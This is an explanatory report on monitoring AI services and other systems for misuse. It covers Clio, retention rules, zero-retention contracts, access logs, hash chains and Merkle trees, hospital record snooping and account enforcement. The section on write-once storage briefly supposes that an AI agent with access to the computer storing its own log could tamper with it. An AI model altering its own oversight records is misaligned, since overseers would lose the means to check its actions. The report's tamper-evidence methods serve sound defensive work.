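The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can describe what people talk about, but it doesn't measure how much misuse Clio catches, and real conversations are messier than artificial ones. The researchers also checked for private information after each step and found very little left by the end.

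Clio has still helped to find misuse. It revealed a network of accounts using nearly identical prompts to produce spam to raise websites' search rankings, although no single conversation looked like a violation. It also found harmful content in translation requests, which Anthropic's other safety tools had missed, and harmless conversations that those tools had wrongly flagged. For safety investigations, a small number of authorised staff can trace a group of conversations back to the accounts involved. Used this way, Clio helps investigators decide where to look but no longer keeps users anonymous. Anthropic did not use Clio's results to ban accounts automatically.

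The rule that discards small groups protects the privacy of the people in them, but it also hides rare misuse. Suppose the minimum is 100 accounts. If 60 people are seeking help with weapons, their group will never appear, or the software will merge it into a larger one about chemistry. Lowering the minimum would reveal more of this misuse, but would also make it easier to work out who is in a group.

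The minimum group size can also fail against a deliberate attack. Someone who knows a little about a target could open 99 accounts, send similar messages from each, and hope that the target's conversation joins the group and influences its description. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google system modelled partly on Clio, is designed to close such gaps. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that including or removing any one conversation barely changes the result. Clio relies on a model to follow instructions to leave out private details, but this mathematical guarantee holds even if the model fails to do so. The noise removes some detail, especially about small groups, so Urania is even less suited than Clio to finding rare misuse.

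#### Zero-retention contracts

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store a business customer's requests and answers once the model has replied. A hospital or law firm may insist on this before it lets staff use a model. The contract protects the customer's data from a breach at the provider and from the provider's own reviewers.

The provider can still run a classifier on the conversation before deleting it and keep the result. Anthropic's published terms in 2025 allowed it to keep safety-classifier results for such customers. But a reviewer who investigates an alert has only the score, with all the problems of a log without text. If the classifier misses misuse, the provider has almost no evidence of it.

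The contract can fill much of this gap by requiring the customer to keep its own log and investigate when the provider sends an alert. Before signing, the provider should find out whether the customer can do this, perhaps by sending a test alert and asking for the matching entry. The arrangement makes sense for a hospital that already audits its staff. It is much riskier for a new company that resells access to anonymous users, and a provider should not offer it to such a company. A dishonest customer could also deny that anything happened, so the arrangement is a poor fit for models that could help with the most serious kinds of harm.

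#### Logging who reads the log

All these protections depend on the people who can open the data. Randall reports that a now-retired SEC employee repeatedly opened details of an active investigation from home without permission or need. She let her adult son look at the screen while she left the room, and he posted a screenshot on X. The SEC's internal watchdog referred the case to prosecutors, who declined to bring charges.

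The case shows that staff at an organisation that investigates misuse can commit it themselves. The American Securities Association used the case to argue against CAT, which must support at least 3,000 simultaneous users, but the employee had opened a different SEC system, so the case doesn't show a weakness in CAT itself. CAT's rules require its operator to record all access to the customer database and every search of it, and to produce regular reports.

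An AI provider can do the same by recording the reviewer, time, conversation and case number whenever someone opens a user's text. This second log is much smaller than the main one. If 20 reviewers each open 100 conversations a day, it gains 2,000 daily entries, few enough for a separate team to check any that have no matching case. It should also record searches, because a reviewer who searches for a former partner's name has misused the system even if nothing comes up. The log can't show whether someone else saw the screen, so the provider may want to allow access to the most sensitive conversations only from its offices.

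### Whether monitoring puts honest people off

A person who suspects that a stranger may read a conversation might not ask about an illness, an abusive partner or a legal problem. One objection to monitoring is therefore that it would drive away people who need help without stopping determined offenders, who would take precautions.

Some evidence from outside AI suggests that people avoid lawful activities when they think they are being watched. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism. Views dropped after June 2013, when news reports revealed the extent of the US government's internet surveillance. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so many of the people who stopped were probably doing nothing wrong. However, the study compares periods before and after a news event, so other changes in public interest may explain part of the drop.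 People may also be less afraid of a company that can close their account than of a government that can arrest them.

The on-screen warnings at Vanderbilt are more direct evidence that monitoring can change what users do when they see it at the moment they act. Nearly a fifth of the users who saw a warning turned back.

Narrow rules make monitoring less intrusive. A provider could let people read a conversation only after an alert about a listed type of serious harm, mask the user's name, and forbid any other use of the text. Supporters of monitoring say such rules answer the objection, but users decide whether to stay silent based on what they believe about monitoring, and few read a provider's privacy policy. The readers in Penney's study changed their behaviour because of news reports, not because anyone had contacted them.

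Narrow rules also don't help much if most alerts are wrong, because reviewers still read many innocent people's conversations. More precise alerts therefore protect privacy as well as saving reviewers' time.

A provider can give users a better basis for trust by publishing how many conversations its staff opened in a year, for which types of harm, and how many turned out to be innocent. It could also tell innocent users afterwards that someone had read their conversation and why. The message would alarm some users, and a few might leave, but users can't challenge an unjustified review unless they know it happened.

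## Keeping logs long enough and protecting them from alteration

An investigator may need a log entry years after the event. The entry must still exist, and the investigator must be able to show that nobody has changed it. Keeping every entry forever would make sure it was still available, but would harm privacy more as the logs grew.

### Retention periods in law and in providers' terms

Financial firms must keep order records for years, while AI providers delete many business customers' conversations within about a month. The providers' retention periods below come from OpenAI's terms for API customers and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* (for businesses) and *How long do you store my data?* (for consumers).

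| Log or record | How long the organisation keeps it |
|---|---|
| US hospitals, under HIPAA | Six years for documents that the Security Rule requires; lawyers disagree about whether these include audit logs |
| US brokers, under SEC Rule 17a-4 | Three years for orders and business messages, six years for the main ledgers of trades |
| EU investment firms and trading venues | Five years for orders |
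| High-risk AI systems in the EU | Normally at least six months, once the duty applies |
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it |
| Anthropic's API, ordinary use | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's consumer apps, ordinary use | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days more |
| Anthropic, flagged use | Up to two years for the text, up to seven years for the classifier scores |

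Lawyers disagree about whether HIPAA requires hospitals to keep audit logs for six years. The disputed sentence sets that period for security policies and for written records of any "action, activity, or assessment" that the Security Rule requires hospitals to document. Some lawyers treat the audit log as such a record because it lists activity. Others think a hospital must keep proof that it reviewed the log, such as a signed report, but may delete the log itself sooner.

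The narrower reading seems to fit the wording better, since the rule requires hospitals to "record and examine" activity and uses "document" for other duties. Keeping logs for six years is still safer, because the government can seek penalties for up to six years after a violation, and a hospital that has deleted its log may be unable to show that its staff did nothing wrong.

Firms in the EU must also keep their analysis of any suspicious order or trade for five years, including their reasons for not sending a STOR. A regulator can then check why a firm closed an alert years earlier. An AI provider should keep a reviewer's reasons for closing an alert, with enough of the conversation for someone else to judge those reasons.

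### Thirty days for the most capable models

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has normally required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even from customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. A classifier can detect this pattern only if it can compare the requests. By November the rule covered six models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

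Keeping logs for a month is ample for an attack that takes an afternoon, but short for misuse that builds up slowly, unless an early alert lets the provider keep the conversations for longer. Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude, for example, ran from May to July.

Many banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses found it hard to accept even 30 days of retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and sends any alert to the customer's staff to review. During the rollout, Anthropic lets eligible customers use some of the covered models with zero retention.

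OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but doesn't see the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it. For severe risks, its API terms allow OpenAI to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models after written notice, then store and read the conversations that its classifiers flag.

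These systems let a provider look for patterns over time, but like zero-retention contracts, they leave the evidence with the customer, who may be the one misusing the model.

### Keeping data at least as long as misuse takes to surface

Designers can start by keeping each log entry for at least as long as the kind of misuse it would help reveal usually takes to come to light, plus the time needed to find and copy the evidence.

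Oliver McGowan was a teenager whose death in 2016 led to mandatory training for NHS staff on learning disability and autism. *Investigation into NHS staff over access to teenager’s records* (Dean, 2026) reports that at least five staff at a Bristol hospital trust may have opened his records since he died. Two nurses and a nursing student were under formal investigation in September 2026, and the trust's chief medical officer was reviewing another person's access. A doctor who had left the trust had reported the matter to the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors. The trust was still asking other former employees why they had opened the records and could not yet give a final number.

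Those accesses could have happened at any time in ten years. If a hospital deletes its log after six years, an inquiry that starts in September 2026 can find no accesses from before September 2020. Even years after a death like Oliver's, each new inquiry or news report can tempt more staff to look at the records.

Other cases have also taken years to surface. The Florida hospital received the nurse's complaint nearly two years after the clerk began searching its records. J.M. asked the Finnish bank about accesses that were more than four years old, and the Finnish nurse waited about as long before anyone checked who had opened her file.

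A hospital can find improper access sooner when it knows which records to check. After a mass stabbing in Southport in July 2024, a hospital group in Liverpool checked within days who had opened patient records. According to the health service magazine HSJ, the group disciplined nearly 50 staff for opening victims' records. A hospital can run such a check for any patient in the news, but it has no similar cue when an employee looks up a neighbour. Hospital staff also told the National Data Guardian that they don't always have the capacity to investigate alerts from monitoring software, so the retention period has to cover that backlog as well.

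#### Working out the period from complaints

A provider can estimate how long it takes before misuse is reported by recording when each complaint arrived and when the misuse happened. Suppose that out of 100 complaints about scams, 40 arrive within 30 days of the misuse, 35 more within six months, 20 more within two years, and the last five after that.

| Retention period | Complaints the provider can still check | Stored data, compared with 30 days |
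|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 40 | 1 |
| Six months | 75 | About 6 times as much |
| Two years | 95 | About 24 times as much |

If logs are kept for six months instead of 30 days, 35 more complaints arrive while the relevant logs still exist. Extending the period to two years adds only 20 more and makes the store four times as large. Two years might be justified for requests for help with weapons but is hard to defend for spam.

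A provider that sets its log retention period by looking only at confirmed cases will make it too short. If it deletes all logs after 30 days, it can't confirm any complaint about older use, so all misuse will appear to surface within a month. It should also count the complaints that arrived too late to check.

The provider also needs time to act. If a complaint arrives on day 29 of a 30-day retention period, the reviewer has one day before the logs are deleted. Staff should therefore be able to suspend deletion of an account's logs as soon as a plausible complaint arrives, before anyone has decided whether it is valid.

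Appeals also set a minimum retention period. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be able to contest what an AI agent did on their behalf. That requires a record of the action. If a provider gives banned customers six months to appeal, it has to keep the evidence for the ban for at least that long, and longer if an appeal is still open.

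### Keeping different parts for different periods

A single retention period for the whole log is usually too short for investigators or too long for privacy, so a provider can set a different period for each part of the log. The periods below are one possible choice.

| Part of the log | Period | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Text of unflagged conversations | 90 days | Recheck them after repairing a classifier or learning of a new scam |
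| Account, time, connection details, model version and scores | Two years | Link accounts and find out who was using the service at a given time |
| Flagged conversations and reviewers' reasons | Two years, or until an appeal or court case ends | Review the decision and recognise a repeat offender |

Anthropic follows much the same pattern, but it keeps the scores for flagged use up to five years longer than the text. An old score can show that an account was flagged before. Since nobody can check the score once the text is deleted, the provider should treat it as a reason to look at current use, not as proof of past misuse.

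The weakness of any such scheme is that the detector determines what gets flagged. In the earlier example, where monitoring caught only a third of misusers, the text from the other two-thirds would be deleted on the same day as innocent people's. A victim's complaint is most useful in those cases, because the software found nothing.

A provider can recover some of this evidence by keeping a keyed hash of every answer after deleting the text. If a scam victim still has a message, the provider can hash it and search for a match. This works only if the scammer sent the exact text, since even a changed name would produce a different hash. The provider might therefore hash each sentence separately.

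Business customers can also keep their own copies for longer, but should check the settings. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a business can collect transcripts of its employees' sessions with Claude on their own machines. The default retention period is six years, but it drops to 30 days for organisations that have turned on Anthropic's HIPAA settings. A hospital could easily assume that those settings make the period longer.

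### The court order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a company's deletion schedule. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had infringed its copyright by training models on its articles. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to check ChatGPT's answers for copied text, and worried that OpenAI was deleting evidence when users deleted their chats.

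On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output data it would otherwise delete. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API use, including chats that users deleted or marked as temporary. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, or API customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI objected that the order would make it break its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

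The two sides later agreed to end the general duty to preserve data, and the court approved the agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could return to its normal deletion schedule for data from 26 September onwards, but it had to keep what it had already preserved and continue preserving data from accounts that the publishers identified. In a separate dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

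For about four months, then, pressing delete did not permanently delete anything, though it normally did so within 30 days. A provider can't prevent such an order, but it can avoid promising unconditional deletion and can build software that preserves data by account, date or subject. A court is more likely to accept a narrow order if the company can show that it can carry one out. Customers with zero retention were protected because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve, which helps explain why businesses resisted giving up zero retention a year later.

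### Write-once storage and the SEC's alternative

Someone who has misused a system has a reason to change its log, and that person may be the system's administrator. Write-once storage prevents this by letting users add data but not change or delete it before a set date. Early systems used a laser to make permanent marks on optical discs. Cloud companies now offer the same protection in software. A customer can lock a file until 2030, for example, and under the strictest setting even the customer's own administrators can't delete it sooner.

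From 1997 the SEC required brokers who kept their records electronically to use write-once storage. In 2016, FINRA fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for failing to do so, in some cases for hundreds of millions of records. Brokers complained that the rule made them keep a second copy of their records that they never used in daily work.

In 2022 the SEC gave brokers the alternative of using a system that can change records, as long as it keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. If an employee changes a stored order from 1,000 shares to 10,000, the system must record who did it and when, and must be able to re-create the original order. This suits working records, which sometimes contain honest mistakes, but it is less necessary for usage logs because nobody should normally be editing past events.

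An audit trail depends on the software that writes it, so an administrator who edits the database directly may bypass that software and leave no record. The US certification rule for health record software, *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information*, requires that the software be unable to change, overwrite or delete logged actions. The software must also detect changes made from outside, such as by an intruder who breaks in through the operating system. A hospital may still delete logs after the legal retention period.

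Anthropic applies a similar rule to its own staff. When a reviewer opens a conversation with one of its most capable models, the system records it in a log that reviewers can't suppress or change. The engineers who maintain such a log may have more power over it than the reviewers do. An AI agent that can reach the computer where its own log is stored poses the same danger. To guard against both, a provider needs a log in which changes can be detected, even when the people who run it make them.

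### How a hash chain exposes a deletion

The health rule's official guidance suggests hashing, the one-way scrambling that CAT uses for customer codes. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, and H is the hash function. The chain begins with an agreed value, h_0. Because each hash is computed from the one before it, changing one entry changes every hash after it.

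In a toy version that is easy to check by hand, H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Each entry is the employee number of someone who opened a patient's file, and the starting hash, h_0, is 0.

| Entry | Employee | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
| 3 | 31 | 7 × 29 + 31 = 234 | 34 |
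| 4 | 27 | 7 × 34 + 27 = 265 | 65 |

Suppose employee 31 deletes the third entry. An auditor who recalculates the chain goes straight from the second entry to the fourth and gets 7 × 29 + 27 = 230, which gives a hash of 30. The stored hash is 65, so the auditor knows that somebody has removed or changed something, but not what.

A real hash function has to be much harder to fool. With the toy version, employee 31 could delete the third entry and change the last one from 27 to 62, since 7 × 29 + 62 = 265 also ends in 65. SHA-256, a widely used function from the SHA-2 family that the guidance names, has 2^256 possible outputs, and nobody has published a practical way to find a false entry that produces the right output. But hash functions can weaken with age. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A provider that keeps logs for seven years should be ready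 to rehash old ones with a newer function before the original becomes unsafe.

#### Why someone outside must hold the latest hash

An offender who can edit the hashes as well as the entries can recalculate the chain. Employee 31 deletes the third entry, replaces the final 65 with 30, and leaves a log that passes every internal check. Deleting the most recent entries is easier, because the shorter chain is still correct.

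Both tricks fail if someone the offender doesn't control has a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries. This outsider could be a regulator, an auditor, a customer or another company. Their copy shows a hash of 65 and four entries, while the log now has a hash of 30 and three entries. A SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about a large log, so the outsider never has to see anyone's conversations.

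The more often the organisation sends the hash, the less an offender can rewrite unnoticed. If it sends one only at midnight, someone who misuses the system at noon has 12 hours to remove the evidence. Sending one every minute takes almost no resources and shortens that window to at most a minute. Somebody also has to recalculate the chain regularly, or alterations may go unnoticed for years.

The same method would help where customers store their own monitoring data. Before the provider deletes its copy of a conversation, it could add the text to a hash chain and keep only the hashes. If the provider later raised an alert and the customer handed over an altered conversation, the hashes would not match. The customer could still refuse to hand anything over, but could no longer deny that the conversation took place.

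### Merkle trees for very large logs

Checking one old entry in a hash chain is slow. An outsider who holds only the latest hash has to recalculate every hash from that entry to the end, which may mean processing a billion entries and seeing other people's data.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. In a log of four entries, the software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes of entries 1 and 2, and those of entries 3 and 4. It then combines these two results into a single hash, called the root, which the outsider keeps.

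To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the organisation supplies the entry and two hashes, one for entry 4 and one for the pair of entries 1 and 2. The outsider hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash for entry 4, combines that with the hash for entries 1 and 2, and compares the final result with the root. If the two match, the entry is genuine. The outsider can check this without seeing the other three entries.

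Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof:

hashes needed ≈ log₂(number of entries)

A proof that one entry belongs to a log of a billion needs about 30 hashes, because 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is less than a kilobyte. A hospital could give a patient the entries about her own record with such a proof, and she could check that they matched the root held by a regulator. The organisation should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, so that a recipient can't work out a neighbouring entry by guessing, as a thief could with CAT's hashed social security numbers.

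Certificate Transparency, a system that Google engineers designed, already uses Merkle trees this way on a large scale, for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Anyone can check that a newer version of a log contains everything in the older one. A log operator could still show different roots to different people. Outsiders can catch this by comparing the roots they have received, so a provider should send its roots to at least two independent holders.

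### What an unaltered log can still get wrong

These methods protect log entries from alteration, but they don't show whether the entries are correct or complete. When the Florida clerk's colleagues shared passwords, the log recorded the wrong person, and a hash chain would have preserved that error. If JPMorgan had hash-chained its surveillance data, the chain would have passed every check even though more than 99% of its orders on one exchange were missing.

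An offender can prevent an entry from being written in the first place, for example by turning off logging for ten minutes. Such a gap is visible if the computer that runs the model numbers each request before sending it to the log. If the log contains requests 70418 and 70420, an auditor can ask what happened to 70419. Someone who controls both the computer and the log could still falsify the numbers, so different people should run the two systems.

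A hash chain also can't restore what an offender has deleted. In the toy example, the auditor can tell that an entry is missing but not that employee 31 made it. To recover the entry, the hospital needs another copy, preferably in write-once storage under a different administrator. The hash chain can then show whether that copy has been altered.

### Erasing personal data from a protected log

The GDPR forbids organisations from keeping identifiable data for longer than they need it, and gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. Exceptions include data that the organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. A hospital can therefore usually refuse a nurse's request to erase the record of her snooping. An AI provider would find it harder to justify keeping an innocent customer's conversations for seven years on the grounds that its log doesn't allow deletion.

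Routine expiry is easy to arrange. The provider can start a new chain every day, carry the old chain's final hash into the new one, and delete a whole day's entries when their retention period ends. It keeps the final hash so that later chains can still be verified. This doesn't help when someone asks for erasure before the period ends, because removing a single entry breaks the chain just as tampering would.

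Destroying an encryption key avoids that problem. Suppose the provider encrypts all text from account 3391 with a key it uses for no other account. It puts the encrypted text in write-once storage and calculates the hash chain from the encrypted text. To erase the account's conversations, it destroys the key. Nobody can read the text any more, but the stored data hasn't changed, so every hash still matches.

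The provider can choose how much text each key decrypts. If it uses one key per account, it cannot erase one conversation and keep another. A separate key for each conversation lets it destroy the keys to unflagged text after 90 days and retain the others, but it then has to manage millions of keys and store them somewhere that permits deletion.

Deleting the encryption key only partly solves the problem. A forgotten backup of the key would make the text readable again, and a future weakness in the encryption might too. A regulator could decide that encrypted personal data is still personal data. The rest of the log entry, such as the account number, time and network address, remains readable unless the provider encrypts that too, and then investigators need the key for every search. Erasing one user's text also doesn't remove what other users wrote about that person.

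Key destruction also gives an offender a way to hide evidence, since an administrator who destroys the key to a conversation makes it unreadable without changing any hash. The provider should require two people to approve each destruction, check first that no investigation or court order covers the account, and record the decision in the protected log.

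## Investigating alerts, warning users and acting on the findings

Most alerts concern legitimate use, so an investigator has to look for an innocent explanation as carefully as for evidence of misuse. Whatever the investigator decides, someone else should be able to check the decision later.

### From alert to decision

Suppose an alert shows that a nurse opened the record of a patient who had left her ward three days earlier. The investigator starts by gathering context. NHS guidance for data protection staff, *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals*, recommends searching the log by employee and by patient. The employee search might show that the nurse often looks up her neighbours, and the patient search that six colleagues opened the same record on the day a newspaper wrote about the patient.

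The investigator then looks for an innocent reason. A doctor may have phoned the nurse about a test result, or the nurse may have wanted to learn from her own work, which is known as reflective practice. The National Data Guardian's *Using data in reflective practice to support safe care* points to a statement on when registered staff may open confidential records for reflective practice. But staff can use learning as an excuse. A lawyer for the Royal College of Nursing, the nurses' union, says in RCN Magazine's *Why inappropriate access to patient records is a professional risk* (2026) that this defence can seem disingenuous when the patient is a well-known person who has died, because plenty of anonymised teaching material exists. The investigator can check whether the nurse treated the patient and whether she opened only the parts of the file related to her own work.

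The nurse should have a chance to explain before anyone decides, since she may be the only person who remembers the phone call. The investigator should then record the reason for the decision in enough detail for a colleague to verify it, such as "She gave the patient's medication on 3 March and opened only the medication list" rather than "No concern". If the hospital disciplines her, she should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision.

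An AI provider can follow the same steps, but it usually has to judge a customer without an interview. It can read the rest of the conversation, look for linked accounts and check its records for any approved work. An appeal may be the customer's first chance to explain, so it matters more than it does for the nurse.

### Asking for a reason before access

Some hospital systems require employees to select or type a reason before opening a very sensitive record, or that of a patient outside their team's care. Hospitals call this "breaking the glass", after the glass that covers a fire alarm. Employees can still open the record in an emergency, but they have to do so deliberately.

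Requiring a reason for every record would be too burdensome, as Fabbri and LeFevre argued, but break-the-glass prompts appear on only a small share of records. A snooper can type "direct care" as easily as a doctor can, so the answer proves little by itself. But an investigator can compare it with the appointment book, and an employee who typed a false reason can't easily claim to have opened the file by mistake. Under the NHS guidance, organisations should review these overrides. If nobody does, staff will soon learn that any answer will open the record.

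### The hospital that emailed half its snoopers

A hospital can also warn employees after they open a record improperly. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, tested this at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating. The researchers describe choosing 219 of them at random to receive an email the night they were flagged, while the other 225 received no email. The email said they had opened a record "without a known work-related purpose" and that unauthorised access violates privacy.

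| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again by the end of July | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |

The email warning was associated with a 95% lower rate of repeat offending. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, so the difference appeared before any punishment, although recipients could reasonably have expected punishment. The hospital sent the email before anyone had confirmed the violation, so a hospital could send one even when its reviewers are weeks behind.

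Among the employees who were not warned, 90 repeated the offence, more than three times each on average and nearly always with the same patient's record. About a quarter of these repeat accesses came within ten days of the first offence, so a hospital that takes a month to review an alert will be too late to prevent many of them.

The 95% figure calls for caution. The trial took place at one medical centre, and Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The paper calls the trial "nonrandomized" in its title section and discussion, yet says that the researchers selected the warned employees randomly. Its description of the statistical test concerns Medicaid costs at non-profit and for-profit hospitals, and seems to come from another study. These mistakes don't change the counts of 4 and 90, but they suggest that nobody checked the paper carefully.

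The same monitoring system detected the repeat offences, and it could have missed warned employees who asked a colleague to look instead or used a colleague's login. But if the warnings had no effect, about 84 more warned employees must have repeated the offence undetected. That seems unlikely, so the email probably prevented a large share of repeat snooping at this hospital.

The researchers later verified that every access in the trial was a real violation. The results therefore don't show how an innocent employee would react to such an email, or whether it would make a doctor hesitate before opening the next record. A hospital whose alerts are mostly false should word the email as a question and make it easy to answer.

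### The NHS in 2026

Several widely reported cases made snooping on patient records a national issue in the UK in 2026. SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026) reports that 11 staff lost their jobs and 14 received warnings for opening records connected with the Nottingham knife attacks. At a Cambridgeshire hospital, an investigation began after about 40 staff opened a seriously injured child's records without proper justification. In July, NHS England began a campaign warning staff that snooping could lead to dismissal, referral to their professional regulator or prosecution.

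Prosecution is rare. The data protection regulator, the ICO, has prosecuted 16 healthcare staff in the last decade, but it received more than 300 reports of unauthorised access in 2026 alone. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Cautions Healthcare Worker After Princess of Wales Incident*, reports that even a hospital worker who had tried to sell a royal's medical records received a caution rather than being prosecuted.

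In its November letter, the regulator asked health leaders to confirm that they control who can see records, monitor access effectively, make sure staff know the rules, and investigate suspected violations promptly. It told leaders who had not reviewed these arrangements in the past six months to do so within three months. It also reminded all leaders to consider the effect on the patient and the importance of keeping the patient informed.

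The National Data Guardian published a report the same month, based on interviews and workshops with people who handle these cases. Besides the shortage of reviewers and the reliance on complaints, participants described friction between privacy teams and personnel departments, which work under different rules and pressures. For example, a privacy team may want a formal hearing for a nurse who read a neighbour's file, while the personnel department prefers an informal talk because the ward is short of nurses.

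The NHS guidance makes line managers responsible for discipline, with advice from personnel and privacy staff. Two managers could easily treat the same offence differently. An organisation can make this less likely by agreeing in advance on the usual penalty for each kind of improper access, and by having the personnel and privacy departments work from one case file.

#### Punishing individuals or changing the system

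People who favour strict punishment argue that patients won't confide in staff who can read their files without consequence. NHS England's chief executive, Jim Mackey, called snooping a "disgraceful breach of patients' trust", according to RCN Magazine. The NHS guidance adds that staff who expect no consequences may be more likely to look. The National Data Guardian recalls hearing from the victim of a malicious breach, whose case the organisation did not at first take as seriously as it deserved.

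But the National Data Guardian also argues that staff behaviour, workplace culture and technology all contribute to the problem, not just a few "bad apples", and that cases differ too much for a single response. In *Curiosity is not an excuse*, the ICO's chief executive similarly calls snooping "primarily a cultural challenge" and says that quick reminders from senior leaders after a major incident have deterred staff (Arnold, 2026). Arnold gives no figures for how well these reminders work, but one would take an hour to write, so a hospital loses little by trying it.

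The email trial suggests that being noticed quickly can stop most people from repeating the offence, even before any punishment. It does not show how to prevent the first offence, where news of dismissals might help. A hospital could reasonably send a prompt warning for a first look out of curiosity and reserve dismissal for staff who return after a warning, pass information on or try to profit from it. Even a single look may be very distressing for the patient, so a mild penalty for the employee does not justify keeping the incident from them.

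### When a financial firm must keep quiet

Unlike the hospital, a financial firm must keep its suspicion from the suspect. It must file a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) on reasonable suspicion, without waiting for proof. In the earlier example, where a client suddenly spent £50,000 before a takeover announcement, the size and timing of the purchase could be enough once the firm has looked for an ordinary explanation.

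The EU's detailed rules on STORs (Delegated Regulation 2016/957) require firms to keep a report secret from the suspect and from staff who don't need to know about it. A firm can't ask the client for missing details if the question would reveal that it was preparing a STOR. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU.

Secrecy is needed because much of the evidence is outside the firm's reach. An insider dealer who receives a warning can delete messages, move the profits and agree on a story with the friend who supplied the tip. The hospital already has the access log, so warning a nurse puts little evidence at risk. Waiting also does more harm in the hospital, because the nurse may open the file again in the meantime.

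An AI provider can use the same considerations to decide whether to warn a user. If a single customer asks for a phishing email and the log already holds the request, a warning reveals little. If the account seems to belong to a larger group, closing it immediately may prompt the others to change their payment cards and connections before the provider has found them. The provider might then watch the group for a few days, but only if it can block the harmful requests in the meantime, since it would be hard to justify letting a scammer keep robbing people for the sake of a more complete investigation.

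### What an AI provider can do about an account

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on access, restrictions on sharing content and termination among its possible responses. The company considers the severity of the violation, any earlier violations and what the law requires. The main options have different strengths:

| Action | Where it works best | Main weakness |
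|---|---|---|
| Refuse one request | The request is clearly harmful, whoever sent it | The user can reword it and try again |
| Warn the user | A minor violation, or a user who may not know the rules | Shows a determined offender that the provider has noticed |
| Suspend or limit the account | The evidence is serious but incomplete, or a thief may be using the account | Interrupts an innocent customer's work |
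| Ban the user | Clear and serious misuse | The user can open another account or move to another provider |
| Report to the police | Someone may be in danger | A mistake can bring the police to an innocent person's door |

Some of these actions work well together. A provider that suspects that an API key was stolen can suspend the key at once, tell the customer why, and restore access with a new key, without first having to decide whether the customer was the offender.

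When OpenAI finds a violation that justifies a ban, it aims to remove access immediately and may also ban the user's other accounts. It reverses the ban if an appeal succeeds, but says only that it "may" notify users of the details and reasons. Users can't explain a conversation if they don't know which one led to the ban, so a provider should at least name the rule and the date of the conversation unless doing so would endanger someone or spoil an investigation.

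Appeals are a poor measure of how often a provider bans users by mistake. Suppose it bans 10,000 accounts, 500 users appeal and 100 of them succeed. The provider has found 100 wrongful bans, or 1% of the total, but some wrongly banned users will not have appealed. To estimate the real rate, a second team could review a random sample of the bans that nobody challenged.

#### Reports to the authorities

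OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. In the third quarter, it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement about possible violence. US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they discover. A reviewer can usually recognise an illegal image without knowing what the user plans to do, but the provider has to judge whether a conversation about violence is fiction, anger or a plan.

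Referrals that a company makes on its own initiative are separate from requests by the authorities. When a government asks for a user's data, OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process unless the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five children at her former school. She then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

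O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke the rules and whether to contact the police. The company banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning". *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes the company's standard for a police referral at the time, which was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

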